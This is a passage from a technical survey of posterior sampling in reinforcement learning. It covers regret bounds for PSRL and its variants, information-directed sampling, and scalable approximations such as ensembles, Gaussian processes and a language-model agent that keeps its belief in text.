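$$\frac{(0.08 + 0.1q)^2}{0.18\,q},$$

which is smallest at $q$ = 0.8. Posterior sampling uses 0.4. Russo and Van Roy explain that a rule without randomness that looks only at the current belief would fail here. Once it took the known option, it would be stuck there like the greedy agent, and if it took the new option under every belief, it would never stop.

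Like posterior sampling, the rule has the weakness that it depends only on the belief, not on how many choices are left. With one choice left, the agent would still try the new option with probability 0.8 and earn 0.52 on average, compared with 0.56 for posterior sampling and 0.6 for the greedy agent. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for long runs, in which the best action for a given belief hardly depends on the exact time remaining.

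It also matters which information an agent values. Suppose a shop can display all its products at once and the customer always takes their favourite, so the best action is to display everything. An agent that valued any information about the customer might remove the favourite to find out the second choice, and then remove that one as well. An information-directed agent has no reason to do this, because the entropy of the best action is already zero.

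A rival rule, the knowledge gradient, values a single result only by how much it would improve the next greedy choice. Russo and Van Roy show how this can fail with an example in which a known option succeeds with probability 0.5 and a new one with probability either 0.75 or 0.25. If the agent gives the higher rate a probability of less than 1/4, one success is not enough to make the new option look better. The rule therefore gives a single try no value, and the agent never tries the new option, however many choices remain. An information-directed agent values each try for reducing uncertainty, even if it does not change the next decision.

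In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling beat both optimism and Thompson sampling, including in settings where the other two work very well. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) also reports that it often does better than Thompson sampling, sometimes by a wide margin. Information-directed sampling takes more computation, however, because the agent must work out the expected information from every action. Russo and Van Roy say this can be demanding if there are very many actions or if the information is hard to calculate. The agent only needs to consider mixtures of at most two actions, because one of these always achieves the smallest ratio. Russo and Van Roy left discounted problems to others, and *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) gives a version with a discount factor.

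In MDPs, useful information may lie several steps away. An agent may have to walk down a corridor, learning nothing on the way, before it can read a sign. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) deals with this by planning over whole episodes. The agent adds an information term to the reward of each state and action, based on how much the environments it considers possible differ there from their average, and then looks for the policy with the highest total. A weight sets how much information counts relative to reward. In that paper's analysis, the weight grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the agent explores more in a long run than in a short one.

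## What is proved about the regret of posterior sampling

The experiments with PSRL covered a few small environments, while the theorems cover every environment with finitely many states and actions. But most of the theorems bound Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over true models drawn from the agent's prior. The rates below omit constant factors and logarithms except in explicit formulas.

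### The true model and the sampled model have the same distribution

PSRL follows each policy with the probability that it is the best because, given the data, the true model $M^*$ and the sampled model $M_k$ have the same distribution. Osband and colleagues build their regret proof on the same fact, which they state as a lemma. For any quantity $g$ that depends only on a model and the data so far,

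$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*) \mid \text{data}] = \mathbb{E}[g(M_k) \mid \text{data}].$$

The sampled model and the true model can still differ a lot in any one episode. For example, an operator may draw $p$ = 0.8 for a machine whose true $p$ is 0.3. The two models agree only on average, over everything the operator considers possible.

The regret of an episode is $V^*_{M^*}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}(s_1)$. The first term is awkward because it involves the best policy for the true model, which the agent never gets to see. By the lemma, that term has the same average as the best value in $M_k$, and $\pi_k$ achieves the best value in $M_k$ because the agent chose it for that model. Therefore

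$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret of episode } k] = \mathbb{E}\big[ V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}(s_1) \big].$$

Both terms now concern the policy the agent follows. Expected regret is the difference between the reward the agent expects from this policy under the sampled model and the reward the policy actually earns.

The first choice in the two-option problem illustrates this. In 40% of cases the agent draws a θ above 0.6 and takes the new option, where on average it expects 0.8 and earns 0.5. In the other 60% it takes the known option, where it expects and earns 0.6. The average shortfall is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. An agent that knew θ would earn 0.68 on average and this one earns 0.56, so the regret is also 0.12. The two are equal only on average, since when the agent takes the known option it has no shortfall but an average regret of 0.08.

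### From whole episodes to single steps

The next part of the proof splits the difference between the two values into errors at single steps. Let $s_h$ and $a_h$ be the state and action at step $h$ when the agent follows $\pi_k$ in the true environment. Then

$$V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(r_k - r^*\big)(s_h,a_h) + \sum_{s'} \big(P_k - P^*\big)(s' \mid s_h,a_h)\, V_k(s')\Big],$$

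where $r_k$ and $P_k$ belong to the sampled model, $r^*$ and $P^*$ belong to the true one, and $V_k(s')$ is the value of the rest of the episode in the sampled model. Only the states that the agent really visits appear in the sum, so the data it collects are about exactly these errors.

Suppose the machine's operator draws $p$ = 0.8 when the true value is 0.5, and plans to service a worn machine with two days left. The operator is right about everything else, so the only error occurs at the service. A repaired machine is worth 1 on the last day and a worn one 0.4, so the error is (0.8 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18. The machine wears out on the first day in 20% of episodes, so the plan earns on average 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036 less per episode than the sampled model predicts.

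These errors shrink as the agent gathers data. After $n$ visits to a state and action, the estimate of the next state is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a wrong next state can reduce the total reward by up to H. Summing $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $m$ visits to one pair gives at most $2\sqrt{m}$. The total over all pairs is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly, and is then at most $2\sqrt{SAT}$. For example, with 12 pairs and 1,200 visits, each pair gets 100 visits and contributes at most 20, so the total is at most 240. Multiplying by H gives a regret of about $H\sqrt{SAT}$, or $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

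To be rigorous, the proof must show that the errors are this small. It defines a confidence set of models close to the recorded data, wide enough to contain the true model with high probability. The set depends only on the data, so by the lemma the sampled model is equally likely to lie in it. With high probability, then, both models are close to the data and so to each other. An optimistic algorithm has to build such a set and plan with it, so a poorly constructed set makes the algorithm perform worse, but in PSRL the set is needed only for the proof.

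Russo and Van Roy developed this argument for bandits in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), which shows that any sequence of confidence bounds yields a bound on the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling. Osband and Van Roy extended it to MDPs. If an optimistic algorithm plans with the best model in a confidence set and its regret proof follows the standard steps, PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice that algorithm's regret bound.

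### Why the number of states appears twice

In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved a rate of $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ for any prior. This is $\sqrt{S}$ times the rate from the rough calculation above, because they bounded the error in all the next-state probabilities together.

Suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely states, the agent has tried it 400 times, and the values of the next states lie between 0 and 20. If the values are fixed before the data arrive, the estimated average value is off by at most 0.5 on average. If the values are instead chosen after the data arrive, with 20 for every state that came up more often than expected and 0 for the others, the average error is about 3.9. The ratio of the second error to the first grows as $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of states.

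PSRL falls between these cases. The agent computes the values from the same sampled model whose probabilities may be wrong, so a proof cannot treat them as fixed in advance, but they are not chosen adversarially either. The 2013 proof allowed for the worst case.

Osband and Van Roy removed the extra factor in 2017 for priors that give each state and action its own independent Dirichlet distribution. For fixed values between 0 and 1, the average value under a Dirichlet draw with total count $n$ is no more variable, in a precise sense, than a normal variable with the same mean and variance $1/n$, which does not involve the number of states. They then argue that the sampled values are no worse than the worst fixed ones. The resulting regret bound is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

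They also conjectured that the true rate is $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, smaller by another factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Their proof allows for a loss of up to H at each of the H steps, although the worst case cannot happen at every step of an episode.

### What no algorithm can beat

Lower bounds show how much the regret bounds could still improve. If the environment follows the same rules at every step of an episode, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$. If the rules may differ from step to step, the agent has H times as many facts to learn, and the lower bound is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Osband and Van Roy note that an earlier argument, adapted to episodes, would have given a lower bound of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for unchanging rules too, but its proof was wrong. If it had been correct, their 2017 bound would already have been the best possible.

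These lower bounds come from sets of deliberately difficult environments. Under a prior that draws the environment at random from such a set, every algorithm has at least that much Bayesian regret. Many other priors allow much lower regret, and an agent whose prior already identifies the true model has none.

### Bounds that count information

A separate line of proofs uses the information ratio, the squared regret per bit learned. Suppose the ratio never exceeds Γ. The regret of one choice is then at most the square root of Γ times the information gained from it. All the choices together cannot yield more information than was missing at the start, which is the entropy $I_0$ of the initial belief about the best action. Summing over K choices gives the bound in Russo and Van Roy:

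$$\text{BayesRegret}(K) \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, I_0\, K}.$$

In the example with eight options, one of which gives a reward, posterior sampling has a ratio of at most 1.41, and the agent initially lacks 3 bits of information about which option that is. This gives a regret bound of about 21 over 100 choices, although the average regret is only 3.5. Useful prior knowledge makes the bound smaller because $I_0$ depends on the prior.

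Extending the method to MDPs is difficult because identifying one model in a continuum takes infinitely many bits of information. Hao and Lattimore (2022) replaced the continuum with a finite set of "surrogate" environments, each standing for many similar ones, and claimed a rate of $SA\sqrt{H^4K}$ for any prior. Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the proof behind this set was incorrect. They constructed the set by solving an optimisation problem instead, and also gave a counterexample to the earlier analysis of environments with a linear structure.

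Their own bound is $\lambda\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, where λ measures how much the best achievable value differs between states and is at most H + 1. If the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, λ is also at most D + 1, so the bound is much smaller when D is small compared with H. The bound requires that the prior treat the steps of an episode as independent and that the posterior converge to the true model. The rate holds only after a number of episodes that depends on the prior.

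Taking the worst case over priors can also make a regret bound too loose, as Goo and Hong show in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). Suppose there are 16 states and 16 actions. Under their prior in which all states share a best action, the entropy of the best actions is only 4 bits, but learning each bit incurs a lot of regret, with an information ratio of 2.6. Under their prior with independent best actions, if each state's best action is either action 1 or action 2, the entropy is 16 bits but the ratio is only 0.25. The product of ratio and entropy is 10.4 for the shared action and 4 for the independent ones. A proof that combines the largest ratio with the largest entropy gets 41.7, which corresponds to neither prior.

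### The 2026 theorem

Goo and Hong prove that PSRL has a Bayesian regret of at most

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2$$

for every prior, even when the rules may change from step to step. The prior can link rewards, transitions, states and steps in any way. The first term equals the lower bound, and the second does not grow with K except through logarithms.

They place the recorded frequencies between the two models. For one state and action, let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of the next states, and let $V_k$ and $V^*$ be the best achievable values of the next states in the sampled and the true model. Writing a product for a sum over next states, the one-step error is

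$$(P_k - P^*)V_k = \underbrace{(P_k - \hat p)\,V_k}_{\text{sampled model}} + \underbrace{(\hat p - P^*)\,V^*}_{\text{true model}} + \underbrace{(\hat p - P^*)(V_k - V^*)}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The true-model term is easy to bound because $V^*$ does not depend on the data, so no factor of $\sqrt{S}$ arises. The lemma lets us bound the sampled-model term too, even though $P_k$ and $V_k$ come from the same draw. The argument uses a test that checks whether the average value of the recorded next states, under a candidate model's own values, is close to the average that the candidate predicts. The true model passes with high probability. Whether a candidate passes depends only on the candidate and the data, so by the lemma the sampled model passes with the same probability.

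Bounding the mismatch term introduces a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, because $V_k - V^*$ depends on the data. The factor has little effect because $V_k$ and $V^*$ become closer as the agent learns, and the error in an average shrinks with the variance of whatever is being averaged. Goo and Hong show that the variance of $V_k - V^*$, summed over an episode, is at most 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the episode's regret, so it is small when they are small. Bounding the variances of $V_k$ and $V^*$ separately would leave about H² in every episode, however much the agent had learned, and the factor of $\sqrt{S}$ would then multiply the main term.

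Regret now appears on both sides of the inequality $R \le a + b\sqrt{R}$. Since $b\sqrt{R}$ is at most $R/2 + b^2/2$, this implies $R \le 2a + b^2$. The main rate comes from $a$, and the $\sqrt{S}$ appears in $b^2$, which does not grow with K.

The main rate follows from two sums. The first adds the variances of the next-state values. It is about $H^2$ per episode instead of $H^3$, because one bad transition leaves less to lose later, so it is about $H^2K$ over $K$ episodes. The second adds $1/n$ over all visits, where $n$ is the visit count. It is about the number of transition distributions to learn, which is $SAH$ if they may change within an episode and $SA$ if they may not. The regret is about the square root of the product of the two sums, which is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for changing transitions and $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ for fixed ones.

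An appendix to Goo and Hong's paper gives a regret bound for fixed rules of order $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, plus terms of about $S^2AH + SAH^2$ that do not grow with K. This is the rate that Osband and Van Roy conjectured in 2017, and it holds for any prior, not only for independent Dirichlet ones. The proof does not cover rewards with unbounded noise around their averages, which the conjecture allowed, because Goo and Hong assume that every observed reward lies between 0 and 1.

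The last column of the table gives the factor by which each rate exceeds the lower bound for its setting. The rate $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ is the best possible in one row but not in another because the two rows assume environments with different rules.

| Result | Prior | Rules within an episode | Bayesian regret | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Any | Fixed | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
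| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | Independent Dirichlet | Fixed | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Moradipari and colleagues, 2023 | Independent steps, further conditions | May change | $\lambda\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ for large K | up to $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | May change | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | None |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | Fixed | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ | None |

Goo and Hong also cover linear-mixture MDPs, where the next-state probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions and the agent has to learn only the $d$ weights for each step. An example is an environment that blends $d$ known simulators in unknown proportions. The regret is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which again matches the lower bound and does not depend on the number of states. If the weights are the same at every step, the main term is $d\sqrt{H^2K}$. An earlier bound was larger by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ and assumed that the prior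 treats the weights of different steps as independent. The linear-mixture results require known rewards without noise.

All of these 2026 results assume that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and solves the sampled model exactly. They do not cover agents that use Markov chain Monte Carlo, an ensemble or an approximate planner, and Goo and Hong name approximate sampling and planning as open directions. The results also assume that the true model is drawn from the agent's prior and that the environment resets after H steps. The starting state may vary randomly between episodes, as long as its distribution does not depend on the model.

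### Putting numbers into a bound

Osband and Van Roy's 2017 bound has an explicit form,

$$10\,H\sqrt{SAT\,\ln(4SAT)}.$$

RiverSwim has 6 states, 2 actions and, in the version with resets, 20 steps per episode. For an environment of this size, the formula gives a regret bound of about 251,000 over 10,000 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 10,000 over that many steps, so the bound is useless at this length. It falls below the number of steps only after about 9.6 million. PSRL's measured regret on RiverSwim was 68.8, but that figure is for one environment and the bound is for an average over the prior.

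The 2026 theorem does not specify its constants. Without them, the term $S^2AH^2$ is 28,800 for this environment, which exceeds 10,000. The main term is larger only when $K$ exceeds $S^3AH$, which is 8,640 episodes.

The bounds are more informative about growth. If an agent runs for four times as long, its bound on total regret doubles and its bound on the average loss per step halves. Doubling the number of states multiplies the main term by about 1.4. The rates also explain the experiments on chains, where both S and H equal the length N. Dividing each rate by K gives the average regret per episode, which falls to a fixed level after a number of episodes proportional to $S^2AH^3$ for UCRL2, $SAH^3$ for Gaussian PSRL and $SAH^2$ for PSRL. On the chains these become N⁵, N⁴ and N³, the growth rates that Osband and Van Roy measured. They chose the chains to be difficult instead of drawing them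 from the prior, so the theorems did not guarantee this agreement.

### What the average implies for one environment

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, but a user has one fixed environment. Regret is never negative, so if the prior gives that environment probability $q$, the regret there is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $q$. For the operator who thinks servicing works at a rate of either 0.35 or 0.7, with equal probability, the regret at either rate is at most twice the Bayesian bound. With 1,000 equally likely models, the factor is 1,000.

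A Dirichlet prior assigns probability zero to every single model, so this argument gives no regret bound for any one of them. But the models on which regret is at least ten times the average have a total prior probability of at most 10%. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, point out that a Bayesian bound therefore allows the agent to learn slowly in particular environments.

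Goo and Hong's result covers every prior, but it does not close this gap because it assumes the agent uses the same prior that generated the environment. The theorem holds even for a prior that puts all its probability on one difficult environment, but an agent with that prior would know the environment from the start.

The proof fails for a fixed environment because the best value in the sampled model no longer equals the true best value on average. In the two-option problem with θ fixed at 0.9, the best value in the sampled model averages 0.68 on the first choice, while the true best value is 0.9. The agent earns 0.72 on average, slightly more than it expects, but its regret is 0.18. A small difference between expected and actual reward no longer implies small regret, because the agent can underestimate an option and rarely try it.

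### Modified versions with worst-case guarantees

The usual repair is to make the agent optimistic often enough. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, change PSRL in three ways:

- They widen the posterior by dividing its counts by a constant. Counts of 20 successes and 10 failures give a standard deviation of 0.08 for the success rate. Dividing them by ten leaves the average at 2/3 but raises the standard deviation to 0.24.
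- They draw several sets of next-state probabilities for every state, action and step, and plan with the most favourable one at each point of the backward calculation.
- They start the counts with imaginary visits to an extra state that pays 2 at every step, when no real reward exceeds 1. Actions that the agent has hardly tried therefore look attractive.

With high probability, OPSRL has a regret of at most about $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3$ in every environment, including those whose rules change within an episode. The main term matches the lower bound. The proof shows that the widened posterior is spread out enough for a draw to be optimistic with at least some fixed probability, so taking several draws makes it very likely that at least one is optimistic.

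The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, but for an environment the size of RiverSwim, 500 episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the formula still gives 187 draws for each state, action and step, compared with one for PSRL. To get the guarantee, the designer also has to set the amount of widening and the number of imaginary visits, which makes the method less simple than PSRL.

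Other modifications have similar guarantees. Bayes-UCBVI plans with a high quantile of the posterior instead of a random draw. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) adds normally distributed noise to the rewards of an estimated model. Its first worst-case regret bound, proved in 2019, left a gap to the lower bound, which a later version closed by scaling the noise more carefully.

None of these guarantees applies to PSRL with a single unmodified draw from the posterior. PSRL succeeded on every chain even though its prior did not favour such environments, which is some evidence that it may not need the changes. Osband and Van Roy suggest that a worst-case bound may be provable for a suitably vague prior. Such results already exist for bandits. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* cites three papers with regret bounds for posterior sampling on independent options with rewards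 of 0 or 1.

### Problems without resets

Without resets, regret usually measures the loss against the best long-run average reward. This is harder to bound because the agent and the best policy may be in different states, and no reset brings them back together. The bounds therefore depend on the diameter D instead of H, where D is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to get between the two states that are farthest apart.

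Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, gave an optimistic version of posterior sampling for this setting. At the start of each stretch, the agent takes a number of draws roughly proportional to $S$ from a widened posterior for each state-action pair it has visited often enough, and uses a simpler optimistic rule for the rest. It then follows the best policy that any combination of these draws allows. They first announced a worst-case regret of $D\sqrt{SAT}$, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

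The announcement relied on a lemma that limits the total absolute difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities. The limit does not depend on the number of possible next states. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, showed that this total grows as $\sqrt{S}$ when all next states are equally likely. In the earlier example with 100 states and 400 observations, the total would exceed 0.12 at most 5% of the time if the lemma were true. Since the total can never exceed 2, its average would then be at most 0.22, but the true average is about 0.39.

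Tiapkin and colleagues report that Agrawal and Jia's corrected bound is $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same as UCRL2's. This is a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$ above the lower bound for this setting, $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Agrawal and Jia had left open whether fewer draws would be enough and whether the dependence on $S$ could improve. Tiapkin and colleagues answered both questions, but only for problems with resets.

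## Posterior sampling in large problems

The regret theorems assume that the agent draws exactly from its posterior and solves the drawn model exactly. A computer can do both almost instantly when the environment has a few states. But the state of a robot arm with six joints consists of six angles and six speeds, and dividing each of these 12 numbers into ten levels gives 10¹² states. The agent would need to draw next-state probabilities for every state, then solve the model by working backwards through the steps and covering every state at each one.

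A neural network can replace the table, since it needs far fewer parameters than there are states. But the posterior over a network's weights has no usable formula, and solving the sampled model is still a hard planning problem. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) describe both obstacles in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* and note that most researchers have worked around them by keeping a belief about the values of actions rather than about the environment.

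### Gaussian processes for continuous control

When the state consists of a few continuous numbers, a Gaussian process makes the first step manageable. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) studies environments where the next state is $f(s,a)$ plus normally distributed noise of known size. The agent knows the rewards but not $f$, and has a separate Gaussian process prior for each coordinate of $f$. The formula for its beliefs is the same kind as in the sliding robot example, but with a matrix of kernel values instead of a single value.

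Drawing a model now means drawing a whole function, which has infinitely many values. In their experiments, Flynn and colleagues approximate $f$ by a weighted sum of 1,000 cosine waves. They draw the frequencies at random from a distribution determined by the kernel, so only the weights remain unknown. The belief about the weights is a normal distribution, and a draw of 1,000 weights gives the agent a complete function that it can evaluate anywhere. The approximation also limits the computation, because its matrix stays at 1,000 rows and columns. The exact formula needs a row and column for each recorded transition, so its matrix keeps growing and has 1,900 of each after 100 episodes of 20 steps.

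Flynn and colleagues solve the drawn model by dividing the state space into a grid and working backwards. They can do this because their test problem, steering past an obstacle to a goal, has only two state coordinates. A grid for the robot arm would again have 10¹² cells, so the Gaussian process makes it possible to draw a model but does not make planning any easier.

### Regret when the state can be anywhere

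Flynn and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret of this method is at most about

$$H\sqrt{d\,\gamma_T\,T},$$

where $d$ is the number of state and action coordinates together, and $\gamma_T$ is the expected information gain, the average amount that the $T$ observed transitions reveal about $f$. Osband and Van Roy's 2017 rate for tables, written in terms of $T$, is $H\sqrt{SAT}$. The new bound has the same form, with $d\gamma_T$ in place of the number of state-action pairs.

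Earlier proofs did not properly handle the fact that normally distributed noise can push the state arbitrarily far from the origin. If the agent could keep reaching distant states, every transition would be about as informative as the first. The information gain would then grow in proportion to $T$, and so would the regret bound.

The proof rules this out one step at a time. If the current state lies in a ball around the origin, the next state is the value of $f$ at a point in that ball, plus noise. The largest value that a smooth random function takes in a ball grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the radius. Increasing the radius from 10 to 1,000 multiplies that square root by only 1.7. The states therefore do not spread out much further with each step, and with probability at least 1 − 2/T they all stay within a distance that grows as $\sqrt{d \log T}$. The constants are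 large, however. With a prior variance of 1, four coordinates and 2,000 steps, the formula gives a radius of more than 1,000, although typical values of $f$ are around 1.

The other improvement is that the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, while most earlier bounds were proportional to the information gain $\gamma_T$ itself. The difference is large for rough functions. The table gives the power of $T$ at which each bound grows when $d = 4$. Matérn kernels are a standard family whose parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are.

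| Kernel | Information gain | Bounds proportional to the gain | Flynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 (roughest) | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Squared exponential (smoothest) | 0 (logarithmic) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the power is above 1, the bound grows faster than the number of steps and so guarantees nothing. In 20 simulated runs for each kernel, regret grew at close to the predicted rates and was lower for smoother kernels. Flynn and colleagues drew the true environments from the agent's prior, as the theorem requires. They leave open whether the rate is the best possible and whether a similar bound holds for each fixed environment.

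### Randomised value functions and ensembles

An agent can try to sample a solution directly instead of sampling a model and solving it. Osband, Van Roy and Wen introduced randomised value functions for this purpose. The agent adds random noise to its recorded rewards, fits a value function to all the data by least squares, and acts on the result. Different noise gives a different value function, so the variation between fits is used in place of a posterior.

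Refitting a large neural network to all past data takes too much computation. Bootstrapped DQN (2016) instead trains several networks side by side, each on its own random resample of the data, and the agent follows one of them for a whole episode. The weakness of this method is that the resamples don't vary when every observed outcome is the same. If the machine's operator has watched one service fail, every resample contains only that failure, so every network predicts that servicing never works. The same happens in a maze where the agent has not yet found a reward, because every resample contains only rewards of zero.

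In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer added a fixed random network to each trained network in an ensemble. The trained part learns to cancel the fixed part where there are data, and elsewhere the fixed parts make the networks' predictions differ. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on clusters of data points and found that their predictions agreed too closely in the gaps between clusters, much as in a plain ensemble. Replacing the fixed network with a sum of random cosine waves, the same construction that Flynn and colleagues use, gave more sensible results.

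The other fault arises because a value function learns partly from its own predictions. The trained part has to fit the reward plus $\gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a)$, where $g$ is the fixed random network. If the true reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $g$ is 0.5 at the current state and −0.3 at the next, the trained part has to fit a reward of about −0.8. This noise then spreads to the values of earlier states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues train separate networks for the rewards and for the uncertainty, which gave better value estimates in a cart-and-pole task. Their full method uses these estimates for optimistic exploration. They also tested posterior sampling with an ensemble in three environments without rewards, measuring how much of each environment the agent reached. Posterior sampling did well in a spiral maze but helped little in the other two, DeepSea and a simulated running robot.

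### Q-learning with posterior sampling

Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, give the idea a simpler form with a worst-case guarantee. For every state, action and step of the episode, the agent keeps a normal distribution over the action's value, with mean $\hat Q$ and variance $64H^3/(n+1)$ after $n$ visits. At each step it draws a value for each available action and takes the action with the highest draw. It then receives a reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and updates the mean:

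$$\hat Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)\hat Q + \alpha_n\big(r + \bar V(s')\big), \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

where $\bar V(s')$ is an estimate of the next state's value and $n$ now includes the current visit. There is no model to draw or solve.

An ordinary average would give the tenth observation a weight of 1/10. With H = 20, the formula gives it 21/30, or 0.7. Recent observations count for more because the earlier ones relied on worse estimates of the next state's value.

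With high probability, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{SAH^5K}$ in every environment. This is a factor of H above the lower bound for environments whose rules may change from step to step, but nobody has proved such a guarantee for unmodified PSRL. The agent has to explore a great deal to achieve it. With 20 steps per episode and rewards of at most 1, no value can exceed 20, yet the standard deviation for an untried action is 716 and falls to 20 only after about 1,280 visits.

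In simulations on a chain, a simpler version had lower regret than optimistic Q-learning and randomised value functions. It also did better than the version in the theorem, but Agrawal and colleagues say the simpler version is much harder to analyse.

### What a belief about values leaves out

When a service fails, the operator observes a fact about the machine, but the quantity $r + \bar V(s')$ includes the agent's own estimate, $\bar V(s')$. An agent that treats this quantity as an observation is not applying Bayes' rule. Agrawal and colleagues allow for the error by changing the update so that the posterior stays wider, which is how they derive the weight $\alpha_n$.

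Separate beliefs about values, as in Bayesian Q-learning, also do not capture what the values have in common. How often a service works affects the value of servicing both with two days left and with three, but an operator with a separate belief about each value updates only the belief for the day the service took place.

The Q-learning method also spreads information about rewards slowly. Suppose the agent finds a reward at the end of a 20-step corridor. A PSRL agent that knows the layout adds the reward to its model, and its next plan accounts for it from the first step. In the Q-learning method, each visit passes the information back by one step, so the reward takes about 20 episodes to affect the value of the starting state.

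Exploration weakens over long horizons for a similar reason. Suppose a draw has a 16% chance of being at least as high as the true best value at the last step. The estimate at each earlier step depends on the estimate at the next, so the draws at every step have to be favourable. Over five steps the chance of this is about 0.16⁵, or one in ten thousand. Taking the highest of several draws at every step fixes this but compounds errors across steps. By the rough calculation of Agrawal and colleagues, taking the higher of two draws at each of 20 steps could inflate the error about a thousandfold. They instead use a single draw to choose actions and the highest of many draws to estimate $\bar V(s')$. For an environment the size of RiverSwim, that means about 100 draws.

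### Made-up transitions as a prior

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, replaces the ensemble with a single network. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which extends the Dirichlet distribution to outcomes that can't all be listed. Its base distribution generates made-up transitions, and its strength α works like a number of imaginary observations. To draw from the posterior, the agent gives random weights to its recorded transitions and to 50 made-up ones, trains the network on the weighted mixture, and follows that network for a whole episode. If α is zero, only the resampled data remain, and the agent has the same problem as the operator with one failed service.

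In the DeepSea tests, each made-up transition links randomly chosen states and has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Real rewards are almost all zero or slightly negative, so the made-up ones attract the agent to states it has not visited. Much of the exploration therefore comes from optimism built into the prior. The table gives results on a 20 × 20 grid, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Episodes to solve | Computing time |
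|---|---|---|
| One network, made-up transitions | 602 | 5.2 s |
| 20 networks, each with a fixed random network | 5,210 | 103 s |
| One network, resampled data only | Never, in 10,000 | – |

The single network also solved the 50 × 50 grid in 1,925 episodes on average. The number of episodes that ensembles with fixed random networks need grows with the cube of the grid's width, which would mean about 81,000 on that grid. Diaz-Bone and colleagues allowed 10,000 episodes when they found that ensemble sampling helped little on DeepSea, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

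The procedure departs from exact posterior sampling in two ways. First, the agent counts a transition only to the extent that it surprised the network. With α = 3 and every transition counted fully, the made-up transitions should have an average weight of only 0.04% after 10,000 recorded ones, and Vashishtha found that this ends exploration too early. Second, in each episode the agent trains the previous network for ten more small steps instead of training a new one, so successive draws are more alike than independent draws would be.

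Sampling a neural-network model of the environment is less developed than sampling a value function. One approach uses Langevin dynamics, which adds scaled noise to the usual training steps so that the network's weights are approximately sampled from the posterior. Arumugam and Griffiths report that attempts to implement PSRL itself with neural networks have either had mixed results on hard exploration problems or been limited to small environments.

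### A belief written in words

Arumugam and Griffiths take a different route, in which language models perform the steps of PSRL. The belief is a text that describes what the agent knows about the environment and how sure it is. Three language models work on it in turn:

1. Before each episode, one model reads the text and writes down a single specific hypothesis about the environment.
2. During the episode, another model chooses actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
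3. After the episode, a third model reads what happened and rewrites the text.

None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. In the word game Wordle, the player guesses a hidden five-letter word and learns which letters are right. The hypothesis is a candidate word, which the agent enters as its guess. The agent does not need a table of transition probabilities because the hidden word determines them all.

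The simplest test was a bandit problem with five options, one paying off with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The text started with a Beta(1, 1) prior for each option, written in words, and the updating model kept counts of successes and failures without further instructions. GPT-4o performed all three roles. Results depended heavily on the temperature of the model that draws the hypothesis, the setting that controls how random its output is. At temperatures up to 1, the hypothesis usually favoured whichever option had the most successes so far, so the agent behaved almost greedily. At 1.2, the agent explored more like ordinary Thompson sampling and had lower regret over 100 choices.

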